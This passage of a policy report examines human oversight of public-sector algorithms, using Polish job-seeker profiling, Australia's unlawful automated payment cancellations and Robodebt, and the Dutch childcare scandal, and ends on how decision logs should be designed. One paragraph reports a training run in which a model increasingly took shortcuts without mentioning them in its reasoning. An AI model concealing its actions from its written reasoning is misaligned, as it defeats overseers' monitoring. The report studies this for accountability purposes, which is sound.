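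Despite the low override rate, counsellors influenced the results in ways that did not count as overrides. The questionnaire had no option for homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if the problem was the lack of an address, and poor job-seeking skills if it was hygiene. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer, and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes this as working around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

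These workarounds may have helped some people and harmed others. Claimants couldn't check how they were affected, because the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from them. Claimants also had no procedure for appealing against a profile. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude didn't match their answers, so it didn't treat overrides mainly as a protection for claimants.

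It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law called for help suited to each person's needs. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry instead adjusted the points so that 60% of people would fall into the second profile and 20% into each of the others, without any statistical analysis of their needs or job prospects. In 2015 it quietly changed these targets to 70% and 15%, which no counsellor could have noticed from a single interview. The ministry expected the change to affect more than 10% of the unemployed, many times the share whose profiles counsellors had changed.

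Supervisors with a wider view than the counsellors eventually brought the system to an end. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government abolished the system after this procedural ruling, which did not concern the accuracy of the profiles.

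### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) worries about the kind of fault seen in Poland's quotas. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidelines, that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Many let an agency use a risky tool if a person reviews its output. Few cite any evidence that such review works, and those that discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

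Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The requirement is then harmful, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. If the tool harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who signed off on the decision.

Green's survey shows what the policies require, but not whether agencies would have abandoned their tools if the policies hadn't mentioned reviewers. The Polish ministry might well have introduced profiling anyway. Still, because counsellors had the final say, the ministry could present the tool as advisory even though counsellors changed hardly any of the results.

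Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the tool violates fundamental rights or cannot be trusted, adding a reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would also need evidence that its proposed form of review works and that the tool improves officials' decisions. It would then publish the justification for public review, and could use the tool only after that review and approval by a democratic body.

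This shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which is best placed to run the tests. Under such a rule, Poland's ministry would have had to explain its quotas before anyone's benefits depended on them. But the approving body would still rely largely on the agency's own account, so it would still know less than the agency. Approval would also need renewing, because a justification written in 2014 would not have covered the new quotas of 2015. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective, which would help with renewal.

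Evidence that humans review poorly can also support reducing human review. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. Green rejects relying on algorithms alone, partly because people's circumstances differ in ways that fixed rules can't anticipate. Whether to limit overrides depends on how good the tool is. The bail algorithm's developers had tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, so limiting overrides of that tool is at least a serious option. In Poland, limiting overrides would have left people with profiles that nobody had checked against their needs.

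### When reviewers do improve decisions

Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms holds for most of the bail judges, but not for the best 10%. The Colorado child protection teams probably also made better choices when they could see a score.

An older study of another child-welfare tool found a similar pattern. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The study did not examine what later happened to the children.

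The better bail judges, like Colorado's teams, made good use of information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges had much the same information but used it badly. So someone has to find out which facts predict the outcome and teach reviewers to use them, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

It also matters whether the error is visible in a single case. A hotline worker can notice that a score doesn't fit the family described in the file, but a Polish counsellor with more time or better training still would not have seen that the ministry had adjusted the points to fill a quota.

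Making overrides easier is less clearly helpful. The Polish case suggests that paperwork and fear of supervisors discourage overrides, and *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) lists policy and organisation alongside professional and technical factors that shape how staff oversee an algorithm. But the bail judges could override for any reason, and most of them made things worse. In Allegheny County, staff resisted wrong scores even though they sometimes needed permission. A sensible compromise might be to also ask for a short reason in a few cases where staff accept the recommendation, so that agreeing doesn't always avoid paperwork.

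None of these conditions guarantees good review, so an agency has to check whether the overrides were right. If experts decided again just a random 30 of the 300 overridden cases in each of the two imaginary offices, they could expect to agree with about 27 of Office A's overrides and one or two of Office B's. They would still know nothing about the errors among the 9,700 recommendations that each office accepted.

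## Official inquiries: how errors stayed hidden in welfare systems

Deciding a sample of cases again can show an agency only how often it makes errors. Official inquiries can often find out who already knew about the errors and why nobody stopped them, because investigators read internal emails and question the staff who wrote them. The fullest recent account concerns Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for unemployed people that runs largely on software. Parliament changed the law on these penalties in 2022, but nobody updated the software. By July 2024, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments.

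The software followed fixed rules that people had written and did not learn from data. The same is true of Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. The Dutch tax authority, however, used a model trained on past cases to decide which childcare benefit claims to check.

### From "must" to "may"

Australians on unemployment payments have to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. For most of them, a government-contracted company called a provider sets the tasks and records a demerit for each failure without a valid reason. Normally after five demerits, the benefits agency, Services Australia, assesses whether the person can manage the tasks. Anyone it considers capable enters the Penalty Zone. A first failure there costs one week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. After a third, the person loses the payment and must wait four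 weeks before applying again.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the third penalty worked. A Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the software immediately cancelled the payment. Until April 2022, the law said the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. An amendment then replaced "must" with "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. In practice nobody considered this, and the software went on cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure.

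A human took part in each of these cases. She judged the excuse, but saving the record automatically triggered the decision that parliament had just given her the power to make. If a supervisor had asked whether a human was involved, the agency could truthfully have said yes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 unlawful cancellations. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but an average of 16% of people using the employment service.

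### A good question and a poor answer

Services Australia nearly caught the problem a year before the law changed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, had sent it a draft of the bill. On 23 April 2021 Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the two agencies met four days later, DEWR wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. It offered to reassess if one emerged later.

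Services Australia staff asked what the new wording in the bill would do, and DEWR told them what its policy team intended. But officials would have to follow the wording even if it differed from that intention. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again before the government introduced the bill on 27 May.

A similar misunderstanding arose inside DEWR. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated process worked. The lawyers thought the policy team understood the legal effect of the amendment, and they gave no advice on its implications for automated cancellations. DEWR later told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". One team knew that the software cancelled payments automatically and the other knew that the law would require judgement, but nobody connected the two facts. In Aghion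 and Tirole's model, by contrast, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't.

Other departments were unlikely to notice either. DEWR said it had consulted several, including the Attorney-General's Department, but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of this. Anyone who read the draft without knowing about the software would have seen a change that gave officials more flexibility.

### What the quality checks compared

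Both agencies' quality checks missed the error for about 17 months after the amendment took effect, until outsiders pointed it out. DEWR tested its software against "business rules", the instructions that programmers turn into code. If those rules still called for automatic cancellation, software that cancelled automatically would pass. Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in legislation, but it assumed the automatic step was lawful. Its agreement with DEWR required it to supply only "case studies", and only when DEWR needed them.

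The Ombudsman could not be assured that DEWR's tests compared the software with the law. Such a test may have existed, but without that assurance, a supervisor who has to rely on the tests is hardly better off than if it did not.

DEWR commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the whole system in December 2024. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) suggests why comparing the software with the law would have been difficult. DEWR had documented more than 370 business rules but had not consistently linked them to the law or policy behind them. The documents also mixed rules about people's obligations with rules that only kept the software working. Deloitte recommended a register linking the rules to their legal basis, which would have let whoever drafted the 2022 amendment look up which rules depended on the word "must".

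Staff had to reverse-engineer the software to find out how the system had handled one person's case. Deloitte warned that this also made it hard for the Ombudsman, courts and tribunals to check whether a decision was lawful. The reviewers received no record that a human had exercised discretion where the law required it.

### Faults that some staff knew about

The software also had faults. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's IT staff discovered in April 2020 that the software was keeping some people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second fault with the same effect. The two faults affected 1,165 people. The staff who checked the programme did not find until July 2023 that people had received wrong penalties as a result. DEWR corrected the faults over the next two months, but the corrections caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73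 people. A fourth fault, present since 2018, put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before their assessments were complete.

Deloitte describes the faults dating from 2018 as undetected for more than five years, even though IT staff had found one of them in 2020. These accounts could both be true if the people who knew about the fault didn't tell those responsible for the penalties, or didn't realise how it affected people's payments. A supervisor who asks whether "the department" knew may get a different answer from each team.

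Deloitte also calculated an error rate of less than 0.01% by comparing the 1,326 people affected by these faults with a caseload of more than 640,000, counting cases over five years. It concluded that this rate was too low to justify suspending the whole framework.

The figure is not very reassuring. It includes only known faults, and many of the staff Deloitte interviewed doubted that all the faults had been found. It leaves out the 964 people whose payments were cancelled under the amended law. It also counts everyone in the system, most of whom were never close to losing a payment. All third-failure cancellations after April 2022 were unlawful.

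### Fourteen months from discovery to disclosure

Outside lawyers finally noticed the problem with the cancellations while advising DEWR on something else.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The lawyers warn DEWR that the cancellations may be unlawful |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's head, the Secretary, pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
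| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman |
| 28 November 2024 | DEWR mentions the pause in a quarterly data release |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary makes a statement to a Senate committee |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR starts contacting the people affected |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman wasn't sure that DEWR should have stopped cancelling payments at the first warning, but considered the draft advice of March 2024 sufficient reason to act. By continuing, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. An average of about 36 people a month lost their payments unlawfully. At that rate, roughly 350 people would have lost them between the first warning and the pause.

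Carrying on was much more harmful than pausing. A pause would let some people keep about four weeks' benefit that they might lawfully have lost, but carrying on cost others, who were already living below the poverty line, a month's income that the law might have let them keep.

Even ordering a pause did not always stop cancellations. On 24 September 2024 DEWR paused a different kind of cancellation, for people who had not reconnected with employment services within four weeks of being told to. Between October and December the software still cancelled another 45 people's payments on this ground. Sterz and colleagues would say that the Secretary had formal authority and knew about the problem but lacked causal power, because her decision had no effect on the software.

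The government was also slow to tell people and providers about the July pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found from a sample letter that Services Australia was still warning people in February 2025 that they could lose their payment at their next failure. DEWR didn't mention the pause in its guidelines for providers until June.

Parliament also used the 2022 law to guard against problems like these. It required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias, but set no deadline. DEWR drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023, but after the Robodebt inquiry it decided to wait for government-wide work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have made the rules and revised them later. The rules are still a draft more than four years after Parliament required them.

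### What providers did not pass on

The reviewers at Services Australia depended on the providers for information about each job seeker. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the providers' notes were minimal and generic, and sometimes lacked context. In the examples the Ombudsman's staff examined, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and how willing they were to share private details with a stranger.

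When people explained their circumstances, the result often changed. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia assessed 3,820 people and found that 51% couldn't manage the tasks their providers had set. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the agency also investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them, often because the person had a medical condition or was confused about the appointment.

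Many of the original decisions were probably wrong, because the officials who reversed them had heard from the job seeker and had information missing from the providers' notes. A high rate of reversals alone doesn't prove that the reversals were right, as the bail data showed. The harm had often begun before the reversal, because the software suspended payments in the Penalty Zone as soon as a provider reported a failure.

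DEWR had data on these reversals, but the Ombudsman could not establish how it used the data. DEWR also gave providers a "moderate" performance rating by default when it lacked data, so readers of the published ratings could not tell which providers were adequate and which had not been examined. It first told the Ombudsman that it had an app that warned of sudden increases in demerits, but later said the app was unfinished. It also could not report the outcomes of complaints about providers, although it and Services Australia had received more than 11,000 complaints in two years, nearly all about providers.

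### Compensation and the 2026 restart

By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, averaging about A$1,440 each. It chose to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an official had used the new discretion properly. By its own assessment, about two-thirds of the people had received the wrong result as well as an unlawful procedure. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair, partly because people had to document further losses from years earlier even though the agencies had made the mistake.

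In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised to introduce human decision-makers and to remove automation where the law requires it. The Point (2026) puts total funding for repairs, including some compensation, at A$44 million.

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed two parts of the framework: cancellations for people who don't reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse work. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027, including the cancellations that prompted the Ombudsman's investigation. In an August statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's head, Duggan, had said the October restart depended on successful testing and better guidance for decision-makers. The statement's commitment to human decision-making applies to the provisions that are still paused.

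Campaigners at the Antipoverty Centre (2026) object to the restart, claiming in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that cancellations can happen "without human oversight". The Antipoverty Centre (2026) also reports, in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, that five organisations on DEWR's own advisory group say DEWR has left their questions about lawfulness largely unanswered. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need to see the test results and find out who now makes each decision.

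The original 964 people may be a small fraction of those affected. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* invites claims from people who lost payments for not reconnecting between December 2020 and December 2025, because an IT fault meant these cancellations generally happened too early. When DEWR first identified the fault in 2024, it thought people were losing two days of their response time. Economic Justice Australia, whose members give free legal advice on benefits, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. That figure comes from a campaigning organisation, but it isn't implausible, because the Antipoverty Centre reports more than 80,000 such cancellations in one year before the pause.

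### Robodebt: officials had the legal advice

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The scheme would assume she had hidden income and demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.

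The arithmetic was simple enough for officials to spot the flaw, and some did. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention that problem. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised.

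Ministers and department heads could have stopped Australia's Robodebt scheme at any time. Outside supervisors had less information. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled that investigation. Some tribunal members ruled against individual debts, but the tribunal didn't publish those rulings and the government didn't appeal, so the question of whether the debts were lawful did not reach a higher court. Legal aid lawyers finally brought test cases in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt in one of them was unlawful. The court later said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

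In a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Robodebt Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm and warned of what happens when "concerns are suppressed". Better records of what the software did would probably have helped with the Targeted Compliance Framework, where nobody had connected the facts. They would have made less difference to Robodebt, because officials already had the legal advice and the scheme continued.

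### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority can later demand the money back. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Officials checked the applications that the model scored highest. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked applications received no explanation for high scores.

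The model influenced whom officials checked, but much of the harm came afterwards, when officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. The tax authority believed that the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Many families also came under suspicion through fraud investigations into childcare agencies rather than through the model. Even with a more accurate or less discriminatory model, some parents would have faced ruinous demands for repayment.

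By 2017 the tax authority's own lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had advised that it had acted wrongly in one of those investigations and should compensate the parents. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, but neither could force the authority to pay. Journalists, two members of parliament and a lawyer for the parents kept pressing until the full scale of the scandal became public. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

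| | Targeted Compliance Framework | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Policy staff knew about the automation and lawyers knew about the amendment | Government lawyers, from 2014 | Parents and their lawyer, then an in-house lawyer and the Ombudsman by 2017 |
| Who could stop it | DEWR's Secretary, though one pause failed to stop the software | Ministers, department heads, courts | Tax authority managers, ministers, the highest administrative court |
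| What carried the news | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | Test cases in the Federal Court | The parents' lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |

Outsiders were decisive in all three cases, but this does not show that internal checks rarely work, because inquiries study only failures that came to light. The cases show several ways a warning can fail to reach someone who will act on it, but not how often that happens.

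### What carries over to models that learn

Software with fixed rules treats every case of the same kind in the same way, so a single test can reveal an error that affects thousands of people. A tester could have entered a third failure without a reasonable excuse and checked whether the software let the official decide against cancellation. A learned model may handle one case correctly and a similar one wrongly, so testers need many cases, including enough from each group of people.

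Deloitte's proposed register would also need to change, because a lawyer can compare a written rule with a section of an act, but a learned model may contain no corresponding rule. An agency can still record which data the model uses, what its developers trained it to predict and how its errors differ between groups. In the Dutch case, a list of inputs would have been enough to prompt questions about the use of nationality.

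A model trained on past decisions can learn errors that nobody wrote into the software, a danger that fixed rules don't have. In Australia's penalty records from 2022 to 2024, cancellation followed every third failure without an excuse, and a model trained on those records could have learned this unlawful practice. Selective checking can distort the data too. If officials check one group's claims more often, they will find more of that group's mistakes, and a model trained on the results may rate the group as riskier than it is.

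The misunderstandings between teams could happen with any software. Suppose Nevada's legislature decided that losing the last bus home is good cause for leaving a job. The drafting tool's database would still contain appeals decided under the old law, and the tool might base new drafts on them. Someone at the agency would have to remove or mark those cases, but the lawyers who wrote the amendment might not know the database exists.

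## Logs: what a record must contain to support a finding

In Australia, staff had to reverse-engineer the Targeted Compliance Framework's software to find out how it had handled one person's case. A log could have made this unnecessary, but only if it held the right information. The EU's AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems but doesn't specify what a benefits tool must record, so agencies and their suppliers will mostly decide that themselves.

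### Records that nobody has altered

Someone may have edited a log, but software can make edits detectable by storing in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If anyone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The agency could still rewrite the entire log undetected unless an outsider keeps a copy of the latest code.

This protects a log against later tampering, but it doesn't show that an entry was true or complete when the software wrote it, or that the entry contains anything a supervisor needs. If Nevada's log records only that referee 12 signed a ruling at 10:47, a court can be certain that nobody has altered the entry but can't tell from it whether the referee read the testimony about the bus.

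Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, calls these two properties integrity and answerability. A record is enough to answer a question if some procedure can produce the correct answer from the record alone in every case the question covers. A record fails this test if two situations would leave the same entry but need different answers. For example, a referee who reads the whole transcript and signs at 10:47 leaves the same entry as one who signs at 10:47 without opening it, so no analysis of the entry can distinguish the two.

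### Janssen's criterion

Janssen's evidentiary-adequacy criterion sets out what a record must contain to answer a legal question of fact. An agency could apply it in four steps:

1. Choose a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether a referee could have stopped this ruling.
2. Identify the legal category that matters, and check that the record labels events with it. Janssen calls this typing. For example, a label might mark a passage of testimony as evidence of good cause for leaving a job.
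3. Identify the relation between events that the answer depends on, and check that the record contains it. The relation might be that one document drew on another, or that an official had authority at the moment she acted.
4. If the record contains neither the label nor the relation, treat it as grounds for suspicion at most. It can't establish the finding.

With the Australian penalties, a log could truthfully have recorded that an official rejected someone's excuse and that the payment then stopped. A supervisor might have concluded from this that a human had decided to stop the payment. Janssen would ask whether a human had both the authority and enough time to intervene at the point of decision. A record of how much time passed between the two events would have shown that the official had no time to intervene.

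Janssen claims only that the label and the relation are necessary. A record that contains both is legible, but it can still be incomplete, selective or false. Even a perfect record doesn't help if the supervisor is incompetent or acts too late.

It also applies only to findings about particular events. Janssen excludes fairness and robustness because they are properties of many decisions taken together. A supervisor who wants to know how often Nevada's tool makes each kind of error has to count across cases, which is much easier when the labels are consistent.

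A sceptic could call this close to a truism, since nobody can read from a record what it doesn't contain. Janssen's examples do start from a log without labels or relations, and then show that nobody can use it to answer questions that depend on them. The claim that a record always needs both also seems slightly too strong, because a question in Janssen's planned experiment depends on labels alone.

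In that experiment, three panels of experts would judge the same cases. The first would see a bare log, the second would also see how the events were related, and the third would see all of this plus the legal labels. Any expert could answer "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had not recruited the panels, so nobody knows how much difference a better record makes to real auditors.

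The criterion is still useful as a design rule, because an agency that follows it must choose its questions before it builds the log. Janssen predicts that adding more entries with the same minimal information will help supervisors less and less. For example, a supervisor trying to find out whether anyone read the transcripts would learn no more from a million signing times than from a thousand.

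### Two entries for the same refusal

A thin log of the Nevada worker's appeal might look like this:

> 12 March, 10:42. Appeal 20718. Tool creates draft.
>
> 12 March, 10:47. Appeal 20718. Referee 12 signs ruling. Claim refused.

It shows that a human signed and how quickly, which is enough for a report on the backlog. An adequate entry would contain much more. (All the details are invented.)

| Field | Contents | Question it helps answer |
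|---|---|---|
| Rule applied | Leaving work without good cause, as the law stood when she left | Did the agency apply the right version of the law? |
| Evidence retrieved | Full hearing transcript, 8 earlier appeals | What did the tool work from? |
| Evidence left out | 32 lower-ranked appeals, 3 of them about transport; testimony on her reason for leaving (lines 212 to 219), absent from the draft | Did the tool drop anything relevant? |
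| Model version | Model 4.2, instructions of 20 February, case database of 3 March | Which other rulings may have the same fault? |
| Recommendation | Refuse the claim; first draft saved | What did the tool contribute, and what did the referee change? |
| Referee's review | Power to reject the draft; draft open for 4 minutes 10 seconds, transcript for 0 seconds | Could she have caught the error, and did she look? |
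| Referee's reason | Agreed: "She left because she disliked the new hours" | Did she apply her own judgement? |
| Later outcome | Appeal board reversed the ruling on 9 June because of the bus | Was the ruling wrong? |

A supervisor can now establish that the tool had the testimony about the bus, that the draft left it out and that the referee signed without opening the transcript. Because a draft leaves out most of a transcript, lines 212 to 219 would be just eight unused lines among hundreds without the label. Without the relation, the supervisor would know that the testimony and the draft both existed, but not that the draft omitted the testimony.

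The model's name alone would not be enough for the version field. *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), points out that suppliers change a model's weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release, and agencies change the documents it searches. If the log records the version, an agency that finds one bad ruling can retrieve every other ruling made with that version.

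The log doesn't have to describe each version in full. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a separate "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system an agency relies on. It would cover the system's purpose, data, test results, monitoring and supplier restrictions, and include a change log explaining how and why the system had changed. The case log would identify version 4.2, and the dossier would explain how it differed from 4.1.

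Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers in the research they reviewed often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. The fields about the referee record these details. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't exercise independent judgement. They suggest measuring the average review time per case and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

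Review time is better evidence that someone didn't read a document than that they did. A referee who had a 9,000-word transcript open for 40 seconds did not read it. Even if the transcript was open for 40 minutes, the referee may have been away from the desk.

Kasneci and Kasneci also recommend that reviewers justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. In the example, the referee's written reason shows that she misunderstood why the worker left, which a ticked box would not have revealed. But writing reasons takes time, and a referee in a hurry can paste a sentence from the draft.

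The outcome field stays empty unless someone appeals or the agency decides the case again, so an empty field doesn't mean the ruling was correct.

### A right to audit exclusions

The log field for omitted evidence is the hardest to fill. A tool like Nevada's may search thousands of earlier appeals, but it can pass only a few to the language model. The search software turns the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the documents closest to the query, perhaps the top eight. If the query concerns a worker who rejected a new shift, appeals about shift patterns may take all eight places, and an appeal that a claimant won because the last bus had gone may come ninth and not reach the model.

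Nobody decided that the ninth case was irrelevant, and the referee can't tell that it exists. Checking the eight citations in the draft won't help, because all eight may be genuine and accurate. For this reason Niu proposes a right to audit "negative provenance", meaning a record of what the system found but did not use. Each important output would come with an evidence bundle that lists separately:

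- the documents that the language model received
- the candidates that the search found but ranked too low
- the passages that the software cut off because the text was too long.

Each exclusion would carry a standard code, such as "redundant", "wrong jurisdiction" or "too old". The bundle could give only the year, jurisdiction, subject and similarity score of each excluded document, rather than its full text. Those details would be enough for an auditor to check whether appeals that claimants won on transport grounds are repeatedly excluded. For welfare systems that assemble a case file from several databases, Niu suggests a similar list of the data the system used, excluded or gave less weight. An auditor could inspect all this without seeing inside a supplier's model.

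But a list of candidates has its own cut-off. If the software records the top 40 documents and the decisive appeal ranked 41st, the bundle won't contain it. Niu would also preserve the query and the version of the database, so an auditor could repeat the search with a longer list or different words.

The testimony about the bus was lost at a different stage, when the language model wrote its draft. The model had received the whole transcript, so Niu's bundle would list the transcript as evidence even though the draft didn't mention the bus. Any omission from the Home Office's asylum summaries would also happen during drafting, because the tool starts with the complete interview and doesn't run a search.

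An auditor checks a summary by comparing it with the original and listing the passages that the summary omits. The list will be long, because a 500-word summary of a 9,000-word interview has to leave out most of it, and most of what it omits won't matter. Legal labels make the list manageable. If software or a caseworker has marked every passage that describes persecution, the auditor can look at only the marked passages that the summary omits. The labelling can also be wrong, so somebody has to test it on interviews that people have marked by hand.

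Kasneci and Kasneci warn of "legitimacy laundering", in which retrieved documents lend authority to a conclusion they don't support. They recommend showing the exact passages the system relied on and separating evidence from inference. Niu cites 2024 tests in which leading legal research tools that retrieve documents still produced false statements in roughly 17% to 33% of cases. Caputo reports that such error rates have been falling steadily, but a referee still needs to see the passage to check a citation before she signs off on it.

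### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

An agency could also have the tool write a reason for each recommendation and save it in the log. Courts rely heavily on reasons when they review agency decisions. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* explains that American judges who can't assess a specialised decision instead check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons. The agency may not make up a plausible justification afterwards.

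Language models are very good at producing plausible justifications. A model generates its reasons as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its recommendation results from a huge number of calculations inside the model, and nothing guarantees that the written reasons describe them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that such an explanation "has no necessary connection with the truth". Caputo gives the example of a benefit refusal whose explanation cites factors that made no difference, or evidence that isn't in the file.

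Training can lead a model to leave more out of its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An agency might cause a similar problem if it rewarded a drafting tool for explanations that reviewers find acceptable.

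Human officials also give reasons that aren't the real ones, sometimes without knowing it. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgement. Software is easier to check in one respect, because an agency can run it again. To test whether the testimony about the bus mattered, someone could delete lines 212 to 219 from the transcript, generate new drafts and compare them with drafts from the full version. They would need several of each, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. If the recommendation is the same with and without those lines, the testimony probably made no difference, whatever the stated reasons were.

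This test works only if the agency saved the inputs and can still run the old model version. The log should also include the tool's stated reasons, but as part of its output, not as evidence of why it produced the recommendation.

### Standards for logging

A common standard would save each agency from designing its own log. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standards project on logging in AI systems, sets out what a logging system should be able to do and a common structure for recording events. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are involved because the EU wants standards that suppliers can follow to show they meet the AI Act's requirements. They have also drafted a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

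Janssen examines two other sources of rules and finds that neither ensures a usable record. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, lets an auditor certify that an agency has a working management system, but doesn't define what a record must contain. Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logging, but doesn't expressly require legal labels or relations between events. An agency could therefore comply with the letter of Article 12 and still be unable to show from its log whether human oversight was possible.

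A technical standard can only partly solve this. It can specify how to record a time, a model version or a retrieved document, but the agency's lawyers have to supply the labels for what counts as good cause for leaving a job in Nevada or as persecution in an asylum claim. They also have to revise those labels when the law changes. This work is much the same as keeping the register of rules that Deloitte recommended in Australia.

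### Storage, privacy and staff

Storing text is cheap. A 9,000-word transcript takes up about 50 kilobytes, and 40 earlier appeals of 5,000 words each take up a little over a megabyte. Even if the agency copied all 40 into every entry, 100,000 appeals a year would need about 130 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing them would cost less than three dollars a month. Keeping old versions of the model in working order and paying people to label evidence and check samples would cost far more.

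Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the log contains. The adequate entry holds a claimant's testimony, and in a disability or asylum case it could hold medical records or an account of torture. The log can store the location of a passage in the case file instead of copying the text, so that readers also need access to the file. Once the time for challenging a decision has passed, the agency could delete the personal details and keep the version, the labels and the outcome for its statistics.

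An adequate log also records how long each referee spent on each document. A manager could easily use these times to rank referees, who would then have a reason to leave transcripts open while they did something else, making the times useless. Referees may also avoid overrides if only overrides attract attention, as Poland's counsellors seem to have done. Recording agreement and disagreement in the same detail removes some of that pressure. An agency could also show managers review times only for whole offices, and release an individual referee's times only when someone investigates a particular ruling.

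### Who controls the log

When a tool runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may hold the only complete log. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, observe that confidentiality limits how much information suppliers pass on. They describe a remedy from British finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that they, their auditors and the regulator can get access to the supplier's data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering financial firms special terms.

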